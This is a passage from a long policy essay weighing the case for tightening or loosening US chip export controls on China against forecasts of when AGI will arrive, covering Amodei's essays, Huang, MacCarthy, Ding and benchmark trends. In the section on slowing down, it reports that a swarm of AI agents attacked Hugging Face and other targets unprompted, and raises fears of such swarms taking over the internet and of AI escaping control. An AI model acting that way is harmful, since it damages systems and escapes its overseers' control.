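Shrishak and Birhane's examples of the harm are less convincing. They cite the Commission's own text-generating system, which costs about €7 million over three years, and the EU's aim to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years, when data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These concerns are reasonable, but a civil service can want a drafting tool, and companies can want more data centres, without expecting AGI. To show that the forecast made a difference, they would need to identify a project that the Commission would have rejected if it had still expected AGI in 2050.

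### Why officials leave out the date

Officials may leave out a date for AGI because they do not know when it will arrive. Any single year is hard to defend if experts consider everything from a plateau to a sharp acceleration plausible before 2030. Leaving the date out also makes it easier to get people to agree. Biden addressed his memorandum to more than twenty senior officials, who are unlikely to have shared a timeline. By McGuire's account, his colleagues could support the 2022 chip controls while disagreeing about whether scaling laws would hold. They might have had more trouble agreeing on a forecast for a specific year, such as 2027.

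Von der Leyen's experience gives other leaders another reason to be careful. They may also have strategic reasons, since a public American forecast of AGI in two years could encourage China to move faster. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex, and Congress has allowed the Pentagon's committee to write one, so officials may have written down dates that outsiders cannot see.

Such vague wording makes it hard to tell later whether officials understood what was coming. Brainard's "coming years" could include 2035, and Biden's statement that AI "may continue" to improve is compatible with every outcome, including no improvement. Officials can claim to have foreseen AGI if it arrives in 2028, or point out that they never predicted it if it has not arrived by 2045. Readers can usually check only whether an agency met its deadline, not whether its view of the technology was right.

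| Document or speech | Treatment of AGI's arrival | What a reader can check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | No date | Whether the armed forces and intelligence agencies were "AI-ready" | 2025 |
| Government Office for Science scenarios, 2023 | Several futures | Which scenario came closest | 2030 |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Rapid progress assumed, no date | Whether the government began testing frontier models | April 2025 |
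| Von der Leyen's budget speech, 2025 | AI to approach human reasoning "next year" | Whether it did, though she named no test | End of 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | No date | Nothing about AGI's arrival | – |
| McCallum's speech, 2025 | Rapid progress assumed, no date | Nothing about AGI's arrival | – |
| Defence authorisation act, 2025 | Study of several time horizons | Whether the committee reports | 31 January 2027 |
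| ODNI's threat assessment, 2026 | Horizon of about a year | Whether China has become the leader in AI | 2030 |
| National Cyber Security Centre's judgement | Date for a narrower capability | Whether attackers use AI at scale on critical infrastructure | 2028 |

A forecast can be checkable without naming a single year, and other methods are often better. The National Cyber Security Centre combined a year with a word that stands for a range of probabilities. Biden could have added to his testing programme by naming results that would change the wider strategy, such as a model completing a set share of an AI laboratory's research tasks. Scenarios help people prepare, but a set ranging from disappointing progress to near-AGI is hard to prove wrong unless each scenario is given a likelihood.

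The Pentagon committee's report, due by 31 January 2027, is the next opportunity to offer a forecast that can be checked against events. The deputy secretary of defense must publish the unclassified part. Congress did not ask for probabilities or a definition of AGI, so the committee could meet its obligations without offering such a forecast.

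## The case for tightening controls before a breakthrough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the United States should cut off China's supply of advanced chips before very powerful AI arrives, because even a short lead at that point could last. In 2026 he added that American companies should slow down for safety, but by no more than their lead over China, which tighter controls would help preserve. Fairly good evidence supports one of his premises, that AI is already speeding up AI research, but the evidence that a lead of months would be decisive is much weaker.

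### The argument in January 2025

Amodei set out his case a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to American models at lower cost. The release raised doubts about whether the controls were working. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that it made them even more important. His argument has five steps:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
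2. Building it will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
3. Whoever has it first might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI.
4. China's own chips will not be able to compete with American ones any time soon.
5. The United States should therefore stop China from getting millions of chips, and only well-enforced export controls can do that.

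If the controls fail, Amodei expects a "bipolar world" in which both the United States and China have such AI. He thinks China could then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If the controls succeed, the United States and its allies will have the technology to themselves, at least for a while. He says the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits.

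Amodei reconciles DeepSeek's low costs with the claim that compute decides who reaches AGI. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40 per cent model to $5 million, but companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model. He guesses that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, which would make DeepSeek's savings roughly in line with the trend. On this view, better algorithms are a reason to keep the controls, because they let China do more with every chip it obtains.

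He also disputed that DeepSeek was short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000, worth about $1 billion. He guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American AI companies had. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

Two of the steps now look weaker. On CSIS's projection, a simple count would put China's stock in the millions of chips by the end of 2025, so Amodei's threshold makes sense only if it refers to good chips that one developer can use together. He also expected the controls to greatly widen the gap in chips, but by his own estimates the gap between models has barely changed. In January 2025 he put DeepSeek's best basic model level with American models seven to ten months older. In November 2026 he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to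 Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Comparing these estimates doesn't cleanly test the controls, because Washington loosened them in between and Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

Chhabra, the former NSC official who now works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories also make up for their shortage of compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chhabra (2025) described this as free-riding on American investment. The practice also suggests that restricting chips may not be enough to preserve a lead while American companies sell access to their best models.

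### The closing window

Restricting chip exports gives China a reason to make its own chips, which could eventually leave the United States with fewer customers and less influence. Gregory Allen of CSIS accepted in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule might push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, but not fast enough to matter. He said the alternative to American AI chips was no AI chips, rather than Chinese ones. A chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even huge investments into advanced production, and TIME paraphrases him as saying that China does not have that long if AGI is on the horizon.

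This part of the case depends most on when AGI arrives. The benefit of the controls comes early, while China is short of chips, and many of the drawbacks come later, once Chinese factories have caught up. If AGI arrives before then, the United States gets the benefit when it matters and faces those drawbacks after the contest is over. A government that expects AGI in 2027 rather than 2045 therefore has an additional reason to tighten controls now.

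Allen's "no AI chips" is an exaggeration. CSIS expected Huawei to supply 1.9 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025, although they are weaker than Nvidia's. The starting point of the five to ten years is also unclear. If they began with Allen's remark, they end between 2030 and 2035. But China has had a strong reason to replace American chips since at least the October 2022 controls, and counting from then gives late 2027 to late 2032. CSIS also relayed reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme-ultraviolet machine, the type that prints the finest chip patterns, and hoped to use it for volume production by 2027. Chip projects often run late, but a Chinese breakthrough in chip manufacturing could plausibly come around the same time as the one in AI.

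The case for tightening controls may be weaker if AGI arrives very soon. CSIS thought that China could match the largest American training clusters in the near term by gathering smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and Huawei's products in one place. It expected this approach to fail only when a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. China would not have time to replace the chips it cannot buy before a breakthrough in 2027, but the shortage might not have hurt it by then either. The argument works best if AGI arrives around 2030, which is later than Amodei forecast.

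Chinese leaders may also think they have limited time to act. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay in a newsletter on education and AI, cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics about how Beijing might respond if it believed American companies were close to AGI. It could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the American lead became permanent. This danger exists only if Chinese leaders expect AGI soon and think it would be decisive. People who find the argument for the controls convincing should take the danger seriously, because they hold both beliefs themselves.

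### Slowing down without losing the lead

By September 2026 Amodei wanted American companies to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

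According to Bauschard's summary of the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects overtake them. Amodei therefore combined his call for restraint at home with a request for tighter controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He also wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

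He needs the controls because they let American companies delay their own progress for longer before China catches up. Suppose the Americans are twelve months ahead and both countries would otherwise progress at the same pace. If the Americans drop to half speed, China catches up after 24 months. By then the Americans have delayed their own progress by twelve months, which equals their original lead. If controls hold China to three-quarters of its normal pace, China needs 48 months to catch up with the Americans at half speed, which allows a delay of 24 months. With a six-month lead, the possible delays are six months without controls and twelve with them.

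A lead of six to twelve months gives at most an extra year, unless something also slows China. The most important factor here is how much the controls slow China, and there is little evidence about it. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, cites a Reuters report that renewed chip and distillation controls were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. A slowdown that quick probably came from losing access to American models and rented chips, since a shortage of new hardware takes longer to have an effect.

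Amodei kept this position in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that stricter controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully. He still wanted Washington to cut off remote access from China two weeks after BIS had published its rule on the subject. According to the newsletter thezvi, he backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security measures in Congress.

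The new argument is narrower than the old one. In January 2025 Amodei hoped that the United States might make a temporary lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. In November 2026 he asked Congress for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve future ones. A country that obeys such a limit largely gives up the chance to compound its lead, and it cannot use the months it spends on safety to stay ahead. The remaining argument is defensive: controls stop a less careful rival from taking advantage of American restraint. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had made a similar case for a large lead.

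Trump also fears that China will catch up, but he has cited that risk as a reason for lighter regulation. He answered calls for a slowdown with "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. If he is right that any delay is too dangerous, controls are still useful, but they would not make it safe for American companies to slow down. The blog thezvi argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, particularly because China would probably not push the frontier forward by itself. If China relies on copying, it would slow down when American companies do, so they could be careful even with weaker controls.

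Chinese critics say that Amodei cannot have both cooperation and containment. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts the eventual need for China's help in pacing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The two aims do conflict, but it may be possible to pursue both. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents while many of the controls remained in force.

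### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic says AI is already speeding up AI development. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But Anthropic benefits from looking advanced, and the figures measure only code. AI progress also depends on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results.

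An eightfold gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain overall. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would take 56 per cent as long, making it about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would be just twice as fast. This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. That estimate is very uncertain, but the evidence still best supports a real speed-up.

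Better AI speeds up research, but research also gets harder as people find the easy improvements, so the speed-up may not sustain itself. If each improvement in AI leads to another half as large, the total gain levels off at twice the first improvement. If each leads to a larger one, progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or staff. Anthropic's figures cannot distinguish between these cases, because they measure how much work AI does and not how much further progress each advance makes possible. A better test would be whether progress keeps accelerating at a laboratory whose computing power and staff stay constant. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that full recursive self-improvement is not yet possible.

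The case for controls does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If AI makes American research 1.7 times as fast for a year, as the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic, while Chinese research continues at its old pace, the American lead grows by about eight months. But Chinese laboratories have AI assistants too, and if they get the same speed-up, the United States gains nothing relative to them. Chip controls could limit how many AI systems China can run as researchers and how many experiments those systems can try. A lead compounds by itself only if AI progress strongly accelerates further AI research and the leader prevents its rival from copying the results.

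### Would a lead of months be decisive?

In 2025, Amodei wrote only that there was "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. Treasury Secretary Bessent made a stronger claim in September 2026, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). He gave no date and did not say how large a lead China would need. His department helped write the remote-access rule two months later, so at least one senior official behind that rule thought the outcome of the race would be decisive. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger and that a lead in AI could allow China to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

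Bauschard accepts that the United States should keep up with China but thinks this argument skips most of the steps, such as designing the drones, finding the minerals, building the factories, training the engineers and getting the finished weapons to a battlefield. The country with the best model may not have the best factories, and its advantage may disappear when a rival releases a better model the following month. He suggests asking whether a lead lets one side do something that the other cannot detect, counter or recover from. Triolo similarly complains in The Cairo Review that the benefits of reaching AGI first remain ["unspecified"].

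Amodei's own essay supports them on one point. He warned in 2025 that China might take a commanding lead even if the two countries had equally good AI, partly because of its large industrial base. If industrial strength could put China ahead when the models are equal, it should also offset some of an American lead in models. A supporter of the controls could reply that the United States needs a bigger lead in AI because it is weaker in manufacturing. That is a reasonable argument for wanting an advantage, but it treats AI as one source of power among several, which is far from Bessent's claim.

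The argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, because software needs no new factories and an attacker can use it within days. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were tools of strategic consequence. A country that could find flaws in its rival's networks several months before the rival could find and fix them would have a serious advantage during that time. But a tool can be of strategic consequence and still fall far short of giving a decisive advantage. There is no public sign that Mythos gave the United States the power to disable China's armed forces, and defenders can use the same kind of model to repair their systems.

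Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would threaten democracies even if they kept it. Both are reasons to fear a Chinese lead. But American projects could lose control too, and an American lead reduces that risk only if American companies use the extra time to be more careful.

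A lead of months would therefore be decisive only under fairly demanding conditions. AI would have to speed up weapons production as well as research, or enable a cyberattack that defenders could not stop, and the leader would have to act before its rival caught up. This is possible, and a government might reasonably accept some drawbacks to guard against even a small chance of it. But this justification is weaker than Bessent's, so the drawbacks of the controls matter more.

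### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to use, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out after the September essay. Measures that deprive those companies of chips, or stop them from distilling Claude, also protect Anthropic's sales. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using rules to hold back newer rivals. Sacks added that AI companies had a selfish reason to slow down, because they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

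Amodei addressed the charge of protectionism in 2025, writing that export controls were not a way to "duck the competition" and that American companies would still have to build better models. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with the new rules.

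These replies are better evidence that Anthropic is sincere about slowing AI development at home than that it is sincere about chip controls. A mandatory waiting period would hold back Anthropic's research. Chip controls cost it very little because it sells no chips, but they reduce sales for Nvidia, which opposed the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia's opposition is no more disinterested than Anthropic's support, so neither company's position is much evidence of whether the controls are wise.

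Critics who want a ban on superintelligence think Amodei asks too little of his own industry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by promoting a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic's voluntary measures are milder than the ones Amodei wants Congress to impose. The company plans to try a 14-day waiting period, while Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. It also released two frontier models in the same month as his essay.

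## The case for loosening controls because no breakthrough is near

Amodei wants tighter chip controls because he expects very powerful AI within a few years. People who do not expect it can use similar reasoning to argue for looser controls. If no decisive moment is near, they say, the United States is giving up sales and influence for very little. Some of them thought AI progress had stalled, but the evidence from 2026 is against that view. Others accept that models are improving fast but expect the effects to spread slowly. Their view has held up much better, though it is a weaker argument for selling chips to China than it first appears.

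### If superintelligence is not imminent

The strongest case for loosening controls rests on an analogy between AI and electricity. A country becomes rich and powerful from such a technology by using it in every office and factory, and by selling the equipment that other countries build on. Strict controls cut revenue that could pay for research, give China's chipmakers a protected home market, and push third countries towards suppliers that impose fewer conditions. In return, they delay China by perhaps a few years, which matters little if the gains from AI take decades to arrive.

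Most people who argue this way don't state their forecast, but Mark MacCarthy put his in the title of a February 2026 Brookings commentary, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. He starts from a *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, published a month earlier. They said that chip policy depends largely on whether AI progress will "accelerate toward superintelligence" or "plateau for an extended period". If superintelligence is achievable, in their view, rivals would find it hard to copy quickly. In that case, with China racing at full speed, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

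MacCarthy accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been imminent and only American chips could produce it, but he doesn't think that is the situation. By February, he wrote, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. He expected future progress to come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding abilities, GLM-5, entirely on Chinese chips. Rival models had become so hard to tell apart that industry analysts called them commodities, which compete on price and ease of use. He concluded that without superintelligence to justify the toughest possible controls, Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 was probably right.

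MacCarthy states the condition his argument depends on, so readers know what evidence should change his mind. But he conflates the claim that AI progress is stalling with the claim that superintelligence is far off. Superintelligence could be twenty years away even if AI improves every month. His case for loosening controls could therefore hold without a stall, but only if superintelligence is the main reason for strict controls, and BIS's published reasons were weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks.

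Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Timothy B. Lee, who thought the AI Diffusion Rule looked "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years". He warned that if transformative AI took longer, countries with limited quotas would turn to increasingly capable Chinese chips.

### Fast models and slow adoption

The argument made by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, does not depend on AI progress stalling. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, counts even transformative inventions such as electricity and the internet as "normal". Narayanan's slides for a talk on the paper, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower work of adopting those products and adapting to them. For example, a language model is an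 invention, and an AI code editor is a product. A model can score far higher on a test without any product becoming more useful.

The two authors expect delays at each stage, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. They make this claim about the economy and do not extend it to every danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. For misuse, the authors care more about whether a capability helps attackers or defenders and how well society can withstand attacks.

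Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely use to protect a lead in innovation, and say reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. This position is milder than their readers might expect. The journalist Derek Thompson, replying to them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), wrote that he could understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Kapoor and Narayanan do think controls are a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. They would rather spend the effort on stronger defences for hospitals, schools and power grids.

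Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the argument in terms of national power. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) presents his view that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. National security officials expect a race to AGI that will end within a few years, while he expects a longer race to adopt AI. In a *South China Morning Post* interview, partly reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he says the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States had become the technology's biggest adopter by 1970. Even in the United States, productivity did not rise until four decades after the first electric dynamo, because the gains depended on complementary inventions such as steam turbines.

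Ding tried to measure this ability to adopt technology in his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). He divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into measures of invention and measures of adoption. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 for adoption, compared with 26.9 for the United States. American companies were more than twice as likely as Chinese companies to use cloud computing in 2018. In the United States, 159 universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

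He therefore argues that the United States, because it is better at adopting AI, should concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025). He would fund community colleges and centres that help small businesses use AI.

The theory is plausible, but most of the measurements predate ChatGPT. Other analysts who share Ding's emphasis on adoption disagree about which country is ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China "may already be years ahead" in deployment, having put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. If Ding is right, China may waste much of the benefit of buying more chips because it is weak at adoption. If the Stimson Center is right, the chips would go to a rival that already knows how to use them.

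Ding also told the senators that his argument had "less bearing" on military power and control of supply chains, where being first may matter more. Most supporters of the controls base their case on those subjects. He added that there can be a large gap between fielding an advanced weapon first and getting it to every branch of the armed forces. That is a good reason to doubt that a short lead would win a war, but not a reason to sell the other side chips.

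### Keeping China on American chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the controls gave away valuable influence. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology. He wanted developers everywhere to use the same American chips and software. In Digital Watch's *Winning the AI race means winning developers in China*, he warned that excluding China could split developers between incompatible systems.

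Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. To switch to Huawei's chips, a company has to rework the programs it wrote for CUDA, and its engineers have to learn new tools. Ding told an interviewer in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025) that this was one of Huawei's biggest challenges, and that many Chinese companies would still prefer Nvidia. But if they have no choice, Huawei gains customers whose money it can reinvest in better products. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years (Axios, 2025). By October 2025 he put it at zero.

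Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument. It wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion after the April 2025 restrictions on the H20, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). Brookings reports that the chip had earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in China in 2024. Huang also personally lobbied Trump to lift the restrictions, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Other American companies had the opposite interest. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion of the H200 decision, says that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had begun to support measures such as the GAIN Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries such as China.

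How much Nvidia loses by staying out of China depends on whether it has chips to spare. If supply cannot meet demand, Nvidia can sell a chip in Texas instead of Shanghai and lose little revenue. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) suggests this is roughly what happened, since revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026 without a recovery in China. The lost sales could matter much more if demand elsewhere fell.

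The argument about influence has held up less well, because Beijing refused to become dependent on American technology. Phenomenal World reports that Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20 after Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to its technology. Officials later also blocked the H200, and none had reached a Chinese company by mid-May 2026. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own chips.

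Huang's defenders can reply that Washington undermined the policy before trying it. Chinese officials had seen the United States approve the H20, ban it and approve it again, so they had good reason to expect similar reversals with the H200. This exposes a flaw in the plan, because dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and a customer who sees that risk will look for another supplier.

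China might also have protected its chipmakers without any American restrictions. Brookings compares the case to payment cards. In the early 2000s, Chinese regulators kept out Visa and Mastercard so that the domestic company UnionPay could grow, even though the American networks were better and no foreign embargo had forced the regulators to act. Mastercard did not process a domestic payment in China until 2024.

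Huang's argument is also in tension with MacCarthy's. If Chinese companies can already build good models on Chinese chips, they have little reason to become dependent on Nvidia, and if they cannot, the controls are hindering them. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the second view in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei cannot make up the shortfall even if it produces four million AI chips in 2027, and that the controls should stay.

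### The quarrel over the H200

Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts" and told the New York Times that "we are literally handing away our advantage". His reaction follows from his view that Washington should restrict China as tightly as it can if AI is on a path to superintelligence. Critics could oppose the decision without sharing that view. One speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion objected on business grounds, saying that Nvidia would get most of the benefit while American cloud companies and AI laboratories would face a new competitor for scarce chips and pay higher prices. The same speaker thought it "far-fetched" that CUDA would lock in the world, including China.

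The most candid defence of the decision is Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, which concedes that export controls had "undoubtedly helped" American AI and that few people believed China would ever adopt American technology as its standard. It also accepts that the sales might fail to keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's chips and might even help China somewhat. Semafor considers that outcome "not catastrophic" because the race is long and the United States will do better by moving faster than by trying to hold China back. The writer Ben Thompson, whom Semafor also cites, saw a historical precedent for selling China such chips. The policy resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

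Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made a similar argument in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. He called it a "sensible judgment" that denying individual chips matters less strategically than it once did, and wanted Washington to worry about data centres, power supply and speed of deployment.

The main disagreement is over whether the worst case is catastrophic. Semafor's gamble is easy to accept for someone who expects the competition to last forty years, but not for someone who thinks a few months' lead could become permanent. Because Beijing blocked the purchases, the months after the decision provide almost no evidence about who was right.

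### What happened after the "wall"

MacCarthy's claim that scaling had hit a wall was already doubtful when he made it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released half a year later in the same month as MacCarthy's commentary, had a horizon of about 12 hours according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), more than three times that of GPT-5.

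Progress continued afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that the highest score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch also runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared this test saturated in September, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

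| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | A point has no fixed practical meaning |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model at launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Epoch corrected the set in between, from 50 problems to 43 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | At least 16 hours (early Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Unreliable above 16 hours |

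Each measure has weaknesses. Part of the rise in mathematics probably came before February 2026, and the two scores are for different versions of the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes too few long tasks to measure the newest models well, so its estimate for Mythos is only a lower bound. METR also skips some models for lack of staff time. These limits make it hard to say how fast AI improved in 2026, but they do not make a plateau plausible, because a test becoming too easy for new models suggests that the models are improving.

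MacCarthy was perhaps right about the older kind of scaling, which the scaling laws describe. Epoch finds that models without "reasoning", the step-by-step working that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, have improved by only 6 points a year. If the older approach did slow down, reasoning more than made up for it. Forecasts based on the limits of today's method should allow for a newer method doing the same.

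The claim that AI models are a commodity is half right. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The difference is real but short-lived, and many companies will not pay extra for it. Brookings cites estimates that Chinese models cost about a sixth as much per token, the unit of text by which developers charge.

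None of this shows that superintelligence is imminent. Sullivan and Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate or plateau, and a straight line does neither. It is also unclear how much 14 points a year matter, because an extra point might make little difference to a company that drafts letters but a great deal to one that automates research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* also includes a caveat about fields outside programming and mathematics, where answers are harder to check automatically. In computer use, OpenAI's own figures show steady improvement and no sudden jump. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating ordinary software, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

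### How much slow adoption proves

The economic evidence still favours Narayanan and Kapoor. When Thompson wrote in May 2026, American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), 22 per cent of American firms use AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. That is quick for a new technology, but most firms still do not use AI nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

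AI's effects have come faster where using it requires no reorganisation. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had given partners early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix such flaws. Attackers can move just as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between adoption and misuse predicts this, but people who cite "normal technology" as a reason to sell chips often leave out the part about misuse.

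Slow adoption is also weak evidence against the feedback loop that Amodei fears. Only a handful of companies need to adopt AI for it to speed up AI research, and they are the most willing adopters. AI could write most of Anthropic's code while hospitals still barely used it. To answer Amodei, his opponents would have to show that research inside the laboratories faces its own limits, such as slow experiments or scarce chips, which national productivity figures do not measure.

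Believing that AI is an ordinary technology does not settle chip policy, either. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, so a country that adopts AI widely needs many chips. If adoption decides national power, denying chips to China could hold China back for decades. Ding can reply that skills and institutions limit China more than hardware does. But that would mean only that the controls do little to help the United States. The argument that they harm it would still depend on Huang's claims about market share, and Beijing's refusal to buy American chips has made those claims harder to defend.

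## Two positions that do not rest on an arrival date

Some supporters of chip controls would keep them even if AGI never arrived, because AI already helps with cyberattacks, targeting and surveillance. These present harms are a good reason for controls on particular buyers but a weaker one for cutting a whole country's supply of computing power, since most of today's harmful uses need fairly little of it. Some opponents of the controls would call off the race with China even if AGI were two years away, because they think racing makes war and accidents more likely. The risk of conflict depends more on when leaders expect AGI to arrive than on when it does.

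### What AI can already do

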